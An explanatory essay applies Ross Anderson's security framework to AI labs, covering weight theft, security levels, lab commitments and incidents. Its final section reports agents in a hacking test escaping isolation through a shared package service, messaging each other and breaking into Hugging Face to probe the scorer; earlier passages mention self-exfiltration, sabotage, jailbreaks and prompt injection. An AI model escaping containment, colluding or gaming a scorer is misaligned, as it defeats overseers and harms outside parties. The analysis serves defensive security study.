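# Ross Anderson's four-part security framework (policy, mechanism, assurance, incentives) and its use in AI security and governance

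## What are the four parts of Anderson's framework, and how do they interact?

Security engineering is the work of building systems that stay dependable in spite of attackers, mistakes and bad luck. Ross Anderson, who taught the subject at Cambridge, wrote its standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, which presents near the front a short framework for thinking about how well a system is protected. In this framework, a dependable system needs four things to come together: a policy, mechanisms, assurance and incentives. Anderson had banks, hospitals and military bases in mind, and he had worked on some of them. He started out in avionics and later worked in banking before becoming an academic in 1992 (Anderson, 2020). The book's three editions, published in 2001, 2008 and 2020, are all free to read on his website.

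In Anderson's framework, policy is what the protection is supposed to achieve (not government policy). Mechanism is what carries out the policy, such as ciphers, access controls and tamper-resistant hardware. Assurance is how far people can rely on each mechanism and on how well the mechanisms work together. Incentive covers both the motive that people guarding and maintaining the system need in order to do it properly and the motive that attackers have to defeat the policy.

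Anderson's diagram of the framework puts policy and incentives side by side above mechanism and assurance, and arrows link all four, including diagonally. A change in any part can upset the others, so the framework isn't a checklist to work through from top to bottom.

Other computer scientists also group policy, mechanism and assurance together, but without incentive. In slides hosted by Microsoft (2016), Butler Lampson lists these three as the elements of security and attaches a question to each: what is the system supposed to do, how does it do it, and does it really work? He also describes real-world security as a matter of value, locks and punishment, and advises people to buy only as much of it as they need. But he doesn't list motive as an element, whereas Anderson gives it the same standing as mechanisms such as ciphers.

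### The airport example

Anderson's worked example is airport security around the attacks of 11 September 2001. He blames the policy, rather than the screening, for the hijackers getting knives through the checkpoints. The rules allowed blades of up to three inches, and the screeners did their job of keeping out guns and explosives. (In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of the 2008 edition, he qualified that last point with "as far as we know", but he had dropped the qualifier by 2020.) The policy then changed quickly, first to ban all knives and then most weapons, with some odd results. Passengers could bring whiskey bottles but not baseball bats, and the authorities banned butane lighters but later allowed them again.

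The mechanism was also weak, and a stricter policy did not strengthen it. Some knives are made of composite materials and some explosives contain no nitrogen, so equipment designed to detect metal and nitrogen will miss them.

Assurance was poor. Screeners threw away many tons of harmless belongings each month, yet caught fewer than half of the real weapons that people brought to the checkpoint, whether by accident or as a test. Mechanism and assurance are hard to separate here, because a detection rate describes how the checkpoint performs and is also evidence of how far to rely on it. Anderson treats it as assurance, which fits his definition.

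In 2008 Anderson put the cost of passenger screening by the US Transportation Security Administration at $14.7 billion and called the result fairly ineffective. Reinforcing cockpit doors cost $100 million, less than a hundredth as much, and in his view dealt with most of the risk. This is a rough comparison, with no estimate of how many attacks either measure stopped, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error. Most ground staff went unscreened, and airports did almost nothing to guard parked aircraft overnight. Most airliners have no door locks, so an attacker could wheel a set of steps up to one and put a bomb on board.

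Anderson argues that the money was spent this way because decision makers had more to gain from visible controls than from effective ones. Passengers see the queue and the scanner every time they fly, but few think about the cockpit door. He calls the result "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that produce a feeling of security without the reality. Most of the other players also gained from exaggerating the threat: politicians wanted votes, newspapers wanted readers, equipment makers wanted sales, and academics in security, Anderson's own field, wanted grants.

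Businesses use security theatre too. A bank branch looks solid so that customers will feel their money is secure, but a burglar with an abrasive wheel can cut into the safe within minutes. The real protection is the alarm line to a security company's control centre.

The airport case shows incentives distorting policy. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a later chapter of the 2008 edition, gives examples of other parts affecting each other. Smartcard makers found it hard to stop attackers from probing the chips, and this weakness in the mechanism led the industry to protect less important things, such as the secrecy of the masks used to print the circuits. In healthcare, designers tried a military policy called Bell-LaPadula, under which information may flow up to more secret levels but never down, and it caused more problems than it solved. Careful engineering would not have fixed this,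 because the policy was meant for a different sort of organisation.

### Policy, protection profile and security target

A proper policy model states the protection properties that a system must have, usually in a page or less, and the designers and the customer's top management agree on it. *Security Policies*, a paper from Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, says that people widely misuse the term "security policy" to mean a collection of platitudes.

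Anderson's own example is a bank's rule that credits must equal debits in every transaction and that two managers must authorise anything over $1,000,000. The main threat to a bank's books is its own staff, and banks sack about one percent of branch employees each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. Requiring credits to equal debits prevents anyone from creating money by typing it in, and requiring two managers means that a thief who wants a very large sum needs an accomplice in management.

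The rule leaves the implementation details to the security target, a detailed specification for one product that covers its encryption, digital signatures, access controls, audit logs and so on. For the bank, it might specify how the software confirms that the two approvals come from two different people. Evaluators then judge the engineers' work against the target. Between policy and target there may be a protection profile, which is like a security target but omits the details of any one device, so that buyers can compare rival products, or successive versions of the same one, against a common standard.

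Anderson defines a security failure as a breach of the security policy, and a vulnerability as a property of the system or its surroundings that, given a threat, could lead to such a failure. An organisation that has never written down a real policy therefore has no agreed way to tell whether its security has failed. A product can also fully meet its security target while the policy behind that target protects the wrong thing.

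### Which system, and whom does it trust?

A policy also needs a boundary, and the word "system" is slippery enough to hide where the boundary is. Anderson distinguishes six meanings, most of them taking in more than the one before:

1. a product or component, such as a smartcard or the hardware of a laptop
2. one or more of these plus an operating system, communications and other infrastructure
3. the above plus applications
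4. any of these, together with the IT staff who run them
5. the same again, with the organisation's own users and its managers
6. the same again, with customers and anyone else outside who uses it

Vendors and evaluators mostly use "system" to mean the component, while a business usually cares about the whole arrangement, including its customers. This mismatch leads to security failures. Anderson reports many systems that vendors advertised or evaluators certified as secure because the hardware was, but that broke badly when someone ran a particular application or used the equipment in a way the designers had not expected. He generally uses the widest meaning of "system" because, he argues, leaving out the people is one of the largest causes of security failure.

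The word "trusted" causes similar trouble. Anderson follows the usage of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee seen selling cryptographic keys to a Chinese diplomat without authorisation is "trusted but not trustworthy". "Trusted" therefore describes how much depends on a component, and whether the component deserves that position is a question for assurance. Anderson notes that the word is used more loosely in business, where a trusted system may just be one that won't get the speaker fired if somebody hacks it.

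### How the framework entered the book

The framework section and its diagram appear in the opening chapter of the 2008 edition of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, but not in that of the first edition, published in 2001. The contents list of a September 2000 draft goes straight from four examples (a bank, an air force base, a hospital and the home) to definitions (Anderson, 2000), and the published chapter has the same plan.

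Parts of the idea appeared earlier. In all three editions, Anderson complains that designers protect the wrong things, or protect the right things in the wrong way. But the 2001 chapter has no general statement about motive. Its list of what a security engineer needs to know ranges from cryptography to applied psychology, audit methods and the law, but omits economics. The 2008 version adds economics, along with a requirement that the people who guard and maintain a system be properly motivated.

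Anderson's career in between probably explains the change. While writing up his cases for the first edition, he found that the incentives of the people involved were often central to what happened. He then worked to make security economics a discipline of its own, and in 2002 he helped start the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security.

Some smaller details also changed between editions, which matters for anyone quoting the book. The bank's threshold for requiring two managers was $1,000 in 2001. The 2001 chapter also gave "system" a seventh meaning, which included the media, competitors, regulators and politicians. That meaning was gone by 2008, when the framework added incentives, which partly overlap with it.

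The most substantive change came in 2020. In 2008, assurance meant the reliance one could place on "each particular mechanism". The third edition adds how well the mechanisms work together. A fraud that Anderson had already described in the 2001 text shows why this matters. Several banks stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip, and only the banks' central computers and cash machines held the key. This let a cash machine check the PIN without contacting the bank. After years without incident, a programmer found that he could replace the account number on his own card with his wife's and still use his own PIN. He then stole hundreds of thousands from other customers' accounts over a period of years. The encryption and the PIN check both worked, but nothing tied the PIN to the account.

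### Anderson's verdicts, and the missing factor

Anderson returns to the framework near the end of the third edition, in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020). Incentives often fall outside any formal assurance process, but he calls them the most critical part of the environment in which people have to define the policy. This is a little narrower than calling them the most important of the four parts. In the 2008 version of the passage, he writes more bluntly that if people don't want to protect a system, "it's hard to make them."

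Anderson writes that policy is often neglected. Mechanisms may be independent of policy but can make some policies easier to implement than others. He defines assurance more precisely than in the opening chapter, as an estimate of how likely the system is not to fail in some particular way. The estimate can draw on who built the system and how, and on records such as bug reports and insurance claims. Increasingly, it also depends on how long and how diligently the vendor will keep patching the system.

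Anderson also concedes that the four parts leave out usability. By 2008 he had decided that it was the big missing factor, since most system failures have a significant human component. He treats it as an issue that cuts across the framework rather than a fifth part, with a subtle effect on policy, a large one on the choice of mechanisms and a huge one on how people test systems. Usability matters for programmers as well as end users. Programmers who found an operating system's access controls too fiddly often ran their code with full administrator privileges, which made the controls useless.

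One of Anderson's safety examples is the infusion pump, which feeds drugs into hospital patients. He prints a photograph of two pumps that appear to be the same model, but a nurse raises the dose by pressing "2" on one and "5" on the other. He cites an estimate that accidents with infusion pumps kill about as many people as cars do, in the low thousands in Britain and the low tens of thousands in the United States, and many of these accidents are usability failures. Each pump might pass a test on its own, but having both on the same ward is dangerous, and an evaluation that treats a single device as the whole system is likely to miss that danger.

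### Finding the part that failed

In practice, the framework is mainly useful for diagnosing which of the four parts failed before choosing a remedy. Fixing the wrong one can be expensive and change very little. A better scanner would not have stopped the knives used in the September 2001 hijackings, because the rules allowed them on board. A ban on composite knives does little if the equipment can't detect them. And if the people in charge gain more from visible measures than from effective ones, they may spend a bigger budget on more visible measures.

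The first explanation is also sometimes too shallow. When a nurse gives the wrong dose, the hospital is more likely to blame the nurse than the medical director who bought pumps from half a dozen suppliers. Retraining the nurse treats the accident as one person's mistake. Treating it as a design fault and standardising the pumps' buttons would get closer to the cause, but wouldn't explain why the manufacturers haven't already standardised them.

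Anderson draws on aviation for a possible solution. Pilots have to train on each type of plane they fly, which led manufacturers to standardise their cockpits, beginning with the Boeing 757 and 767, which are similar enough that a pilot trained on one can fly the other. He argues that if nurses needed a similar qualification for each type of pump, using a mix of pumps would cost hospitals enough for executives to notice, and manufacturers would eventually standardise their pumps as Boeing did its cockpits.

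## What should an AI lab protect, and with what?

A frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time, has several things worth stealing or misusing. The best known are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the lab's filters or monitoring. The lab also has training methods, which a rival could use to build a similar model, and unreleased internal models, which sometimes have fewer restrictions than the public ones. Finally, the lab decides who may use a released model and for what.

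A policy about one of these does little for the others. Suppose a lab's whole policy is that nobody may copy the weights. An engineer doesn't break it by joining a rival and explaining the training method from memory. Nor does a customer who tricks the model into helping with a weapon, an outsider who uses a contractor's login, or an intruder who alters the weights without copying them. By Anderson's definition, none of these is a security failure, though the lab would surely consider them all failures.

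### RAND's choice of weights, and its five levels

Most of the vocabulary in this area comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out training data, source code, tampering and the misuse of legitimate access, though it acknowledges that all of these matter.

One reason was that weights are valuable, since they combine everything that makes a model expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs little more than the computing power to run them, and RAND puts that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

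The other reason for the focus on weights was that labs can realistically guard them. Weights fill terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. A model's architecture, the structure that exists before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many staff need to know it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, makes the same contrast between weights and ideas. Feasibility is a sensible basis for choosing a research topic, but a lab whose entire policy was to protect weights would be leaving out other assets because they are hard to protect.

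RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts then scored how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker. The scores are rough averages of the experts' judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

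The five security levels correspond to the attackers that a lab should be able to withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for an easy target
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 threat as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

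A security level is therefore a policy in Anderson's sense rather than a mechanism, because it specifies which attackers must fail to get the weights. RAND also lists security measures for each level without tying them to one lab's systems, and a level combined with its list is more like a protection profile. The lab still has to write the security target, which would specify details such as which machines hold the weights and who can approve access to them. This mapping is an interpretation, as RAND doesn't use Anderson's terms. Two labs could reach SL3 with quite different equipment. A lab could also buy a lot of SL3-grade equipment and still not reach SL3 if it leaves even one route to the weights unguarded.

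### Where the labs stood in 2026

SL5 was still a plan in March 2026, when the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of a draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The Task Force, a non-profit, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It covers more assets than RAND's report did, including research software, inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab's systems as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences against that to later versions.

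Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a determined state, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. Related work is at a similar stage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models and use one-way data links. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is a draft study of threats and gaps.

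Labs had publicly adopted lower levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. For misuse risks, that level is "Security Level 2+". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. But the company can also judge another level adequate, for instance because other developers apply it to similar models.

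Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions RAND's SL4 as roughly the security level the industry would need once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but writes that it cannot commit to it alone. Its existing standard, ASL-3, is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

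The planned protections may arrive later than the systems that need them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a lab approaching that point, but they are aiming for 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. But it had not focused on the matching physical controls, and its target date for broadly hardening its systems was July 2027.

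### Tying security to capability

Few labs would pay for SL5 today to protect a model that can't do much harm. Many have instead published commitments that tie security to what their models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, helped devise this approach in 2023. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), explains how it works. A company names a capability that it isn't ready to handle, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company must have certain protections in place. If they aren't ready, it stops developing more capable models until they are.

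Painter likes the approach because people who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on it. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away should expect the commitment to impose no burden. He also reports that the approach gets security teams more staff, because managers can see that weak security might one day delay a product.

He also raises several difficulties. A startup with 30 employees might have to stop all its research and put everyone on security. The trigger also depends on showing what a model can't do, which is getting harder, and a security rule is not much use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line that triggers it. METR built research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and language models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently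 rule out one of its research-automation thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Painter also expected developers to feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had crossed them. Companies' policies now reflect that pressure. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to certain protections whatever other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It kept some conditional promises, including one to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. Google DeepMind likewise writes that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Painter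 thinks it is good for companies to admit this, since governments can then see that the obstacle is coordination. But outsiders can rely less on a commitment that depends on what rivals do.

### The dispute over ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard. The amendment excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the potential thieves the standard covers. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic said at the time of the release that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but its policy required them if it could not rule out the need.

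Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute. They pointed out that the exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many people that was. An outsider who takes over such an employee's account might get the same access.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. Anthropic also thought employees added little to this risk, because few would be capable of stealing the weights. The research-automation risk was mostly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

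This argument about what the standard needs to cover may be right, but it doesn't explain the timing or address the point about hijacked accounts. In Anderson's terms, the amendment changed the policy, making the standard easier to meet without improving any mechanism. Anyone who compares claims of "ASL-3 security" therefore needs to know which version of the standard applies.

### How the main mechanisms work

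Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. In the plans Anthropic published in 2024, someone who needs the weights gives a reason, confirms their identity with a hardware device and waits for another employee to approve before getting a narrow permission that expires. Most researchers shouldn't need even that, because they can use tools that query the model without exposing the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old targets, includes a possible trial in which all staff would work this way, even for training, but the company chose two other projects.

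Two-person authorisation is the AI equivalent of the bank's rule about two managers. A single employee can request a critical operation on the weights but can't complete it, so a thief needs an accomplice or control of two accounts. The rule fails if approvers click "yes" out of habit, or if one person can rewrite the software that counts the approvals. The second risk is presumably why Anthropic's plan combined two-person authorisation with compulsory code review.

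Confidential computing protects model weights while a chip is using them. A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI chip, which the chip uses to prove what it is and what code it is running. The weights arrive encrypted. Before decrypting them, the chip blocks the host computer from reading the chip's memory. It restores access only after it has done the computation and encrypted the results, so an attacker who has taken over the host sees only encrypted data.

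Existing chips don't fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for part of the protection, and vendors generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. An attacker might also combine operations that the chip allows individually but that leak data when used together. Since new chip features take years, Thiergart and colleagues want labs to press manufacturers during hardware design.

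A more ambitious idea is a dedicated, tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and release only what the model produces. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices. Weights are harder to protect this way because a key is tiny, whereas a model's weights fill terabytes and the chips use them constantly. Securing the storage won't help if the weights then travel unencrypted to ordinary chips, so the protection has to include the chips that do the computing. It may also need to erase sensitive data when it detects tampering.

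### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest mechanism relies on the weights' large size. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping them in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a lab's network, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic's ASL-3 measures also limit outbound traffic.

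As an illustration, take a weight file of 2 terabytes, which is 2 trillion bytes. These numbers don't describe any particular lab.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for the whole file to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 20 million seconds, or about 231 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance, which would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of it would need more than six years under the lower cap. But a thief who used all of it and could compress the file to a quarter of its size would need only 58 days under the same cap.

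All of this assumes that the lab has limited every route by which data can leave. The calculation no longer holds if someone can take data out over a forgotten network connection or on a hard drive in a bag. The draft SL5 standard allows large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, so those drives need their own guards.

The cap also limits how the model can be used. A hundred kilobytes a second is roughly 16,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The cap barely protects small secrets, since a 100-kilobyte description of a training method would get out in one second.

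### What experts would do first

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. The panel ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states first for importance, better sharing of information about incidents second, and rules for what AI agents (models that act through tools with little supervision) may do third. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

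The ranking by cost-effectiveness is quite different. An open library of security resources came first, followed by specifications for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then plans for responding to incidents. Unsurprisingly, neither hardware project made the top six, as a new chip costs far more than a library of documents.

The sample was small, and three of the authors have a stake in the results because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits to AI labs. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. The authors disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The disclosure doesn't list the two hardware projects among the recommendations that would benefit Irregular, so red-teaming's high ranking deserves more suspicion than the hardware projects' rankings.

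### The Mythos access incident

In April 2026 an outside group reportedly gained access to one of Anthropic's most restricted models without stealing any weights. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. It gave about 40 companies access to help them strengthen their defences. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity.

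One member of the forum worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with that person's credentials. The group also guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from the AI training company Mercor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloomberg's account relied on one unnamed person and supporting documents, but the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its core systems.

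If the reports are right, the policy was clear enough, and the group breached it by using a model meant only for chosen companies. The most obvious failure was in the mechanism, because guessing a model's location shouldn't help anyone who lacks permission to use it. Either the contractor's account had more access than the job required, or the vendor's environment didn't check permissions properly. The published reports don't show which. Monitoring seems to have failed too, because the group reportedly still had access two weeks later. A cap on outgoing data or a tamper-proof module for the weights wouldn't have helped, since the group only needed the model's answers.

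Anthropic's statement also depends on what counts as part of the system. No one has reported a security failure in Anthropic's own computers. But Anderson prefers a wider definition, which would include the contractors who work with the model, and security did fail there.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, which is speculation. His point about numbers is stronger, and it casts doubt on the policy itself. Better permission checks might have stopped this group, but they wouldn't stop an authorised user from letting a friend use the model.

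## How much can anyone rely on a lab's protections?

A lab can easily describe its protections, but showing that they work is harder. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson calls this task "assurance" and the task of convincing outsiders who can't inspect the systems "compliance". The two are related, but a firm can be good at one and bad at the other.

Assurance is an estimate of how likely a system is to fail in a particular way, so a useful claim has to name the failure. For example, a tester can try to disprove the claim that an outsider with one employee's password can't copy the weights, but "our weights are secure" is too vague to test.

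The estimate also goes out of date. Evaluation used to mean testing a finished product before sale, but by 2020 Anderson thought most people would find it quaint to trust a device because someone had paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years earlier. Phones stayed more or less secure because vendors patched them every month. Makers of cars and medical devices relied on heavy testing until they put their products online and had to patch them too.

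### How incentives corrupt assurance

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, is Anderson's main example of compliance crowding out assurance. In an earlier American scheme, the NSA tested products for the government departments that would use them. Testing took two or three years, so the approved products were always obsolete. European governments then let vendors arrange their own evaluations, and the Common Criteria kept that model. Vendors shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. In the European scheme, a laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but none ever did.

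Anderson explains the result with a story. Alice's company sells a product to Bob's bank, and Charlie certifies it as secure. One of the bank's customers, Dorothy, defrauds another, Eve, who sues the bank to get her money back. Bob argues that he wasn't negligent, because he followed the industry's standards and Charlie had approved the system. Charlie's certificate shields Bob from liability, whether or not it did anything to protect Eve from fraud. Alice therefore works only as hard on security as Charlie requires, and Charlie has to compete with other certifiers for her business.

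Vendors also wrote protection profiles around what they could do easily. They might submit the code that starts a device and leave out most of its operating system. Such a certificate can be accurate and still give the buyer very little information.

Certification can also go wrong when certifiers don't compete. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no rivals, but Anderson writes that it came to see its role as supporting Boeing after a 1997 merger left the company as the only American maker of large airliners. The FAA let Boeing's engineers take over much of the work of evaluating and certifying their own planes.

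Boeing then needed a more efficient 737 quickly. The new model's larger engines made it harder to keep level at high speed, so Boeing added software to compensate. The software relied on a single sensor of a type that birds and ground crews often damage. Boeing's safety analysis didn't anticipate the software switching on by mistake, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. Two crashes killed 346 people. The eventual fix changed the software and pilot training, and required the FAA, rather than Boeing, to check each new plane.

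### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers attack a protection 300 times, independently, and never get through. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, *n* clean trials give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about three million clean trials to show that a protection fails no more than once in a million attempts. Anderson quotes a similar rule from safety engineering, that showing a system runs for a million hours between failures requires testing it for at least a million hours.

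A protection that fails 1% of the time isn't very reliable against an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the attacks, but attackers look for a route that the testers missed and then use it every time. A model might refuse 300 harmful requests in plain English and comply with all of them when they are written in an unusual format.

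More testing gives a defender only limited protection. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about ten. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds 100,000, a tenth of the total. The chance that the defender has found all ten of the attacker's bugs is about one in ten billion. Anderson points out that real bugs are often related, so one good fix can remove a whole class of them. He still concludes that the attacker has the statistical advantage, and that defenders need simple designs or very fast repairs.

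Anderson thinks a review by people who want a system to pass is almost useless compared with one by people who are seriously trying to break it. NASA dealt with this by paying outside contractors a bonus for every bug they found in its spaceflight software.

### Why AI models are harder to assure

A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of parts that must work for its policy to hold. In conventional systems, these parts behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark an area of memory as data and will then never run anything stored there as a program.

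Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that AI agents often rely on a language model to block unauthorised requests. If the model blocks 99% of them, an attacker can still exploit the 1% it misses. Nobody can prove that the model will always follow a rule, and attackers can use search techniques to find harmless-looking inputs that get past it.

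An agent's permissions are also hard to fix in advance. A phone app does a set range of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which calls for different permissions. By then the agent may have read text written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in that text could influence what the agent does next. Wiping the agent's memory before setting the new permissions would be secure, but it would lose its earlier work.

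Among other remedies, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest having an agent write its plan as program code, which ordinary software would check before running it. They also suggest placing checks where actions have a clear meaning. For a browser agent, that means checking the messages it sends to websites rather than its clicks and keystrokes. But they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

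A later paper by many of the same researchers, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), proposes taking the model out of the trusted part altogether. Developers would treat it as an untrusted component, and as a possible attacker of the software that confines it. Conventional software would check every action the model requests before it happens. The paper sets out three lines of research to support this:

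- separating instructions from data, so that text on a web page can't give the agent orders
- translating each user's request into a minimal set of formal permissions, and verifying the translation
- labelling sensitive data and tracking where it goes

None of these is ready. A language model mixes all its inputs, so to be safe, a tracker has to give each output the labels of everything the model has read, and soon every piece of data carries every label. Translating the user's request into formal permissions is a bigger problem, because existing systems usually leave it to another language model, and nothing guarantees that the permissions match what the user meant. Some of the uncertainty therefore moves from enforcing the policy to writing it. The approach still seems worthwhile, because engineers know much more about checking ordinary software than about checking a model.

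### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while being tested on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Neither uses Anderson's framework, but both contain enough detail to apply it.

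**Policy.** OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. That policy was clear enough, but its coverage was weaker because OpenAI didn't extend all the strong safeguards for its released products to internal tests. The agents also had no good way out of an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other.

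**Mechanism.** The isolation depended on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The service could reach the internet, and agents could leave data in it, so they used it to exchange messages and get online. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as poor implementation, because OpenAI blocked the direct connections but left an indirect one. Sceptics argue that a capable enough agent will find a way out of any container, and these agents did exploit previously unknown flaws. One incident can't settle that dispute, but relying on a large shared service with internet access was an avoidable risk.

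**Assurance.** OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and believed it worked. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then it had studied the incident for weeks, so the estimate may be generous.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff also missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded and crashed the package service. The security team rebuilt it, but the people leading that work didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new message board within about a day. OpenAI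 discovered the full extent of the problem only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

**Incentive.** METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Most already had the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so they had nothing to gain from the attack.

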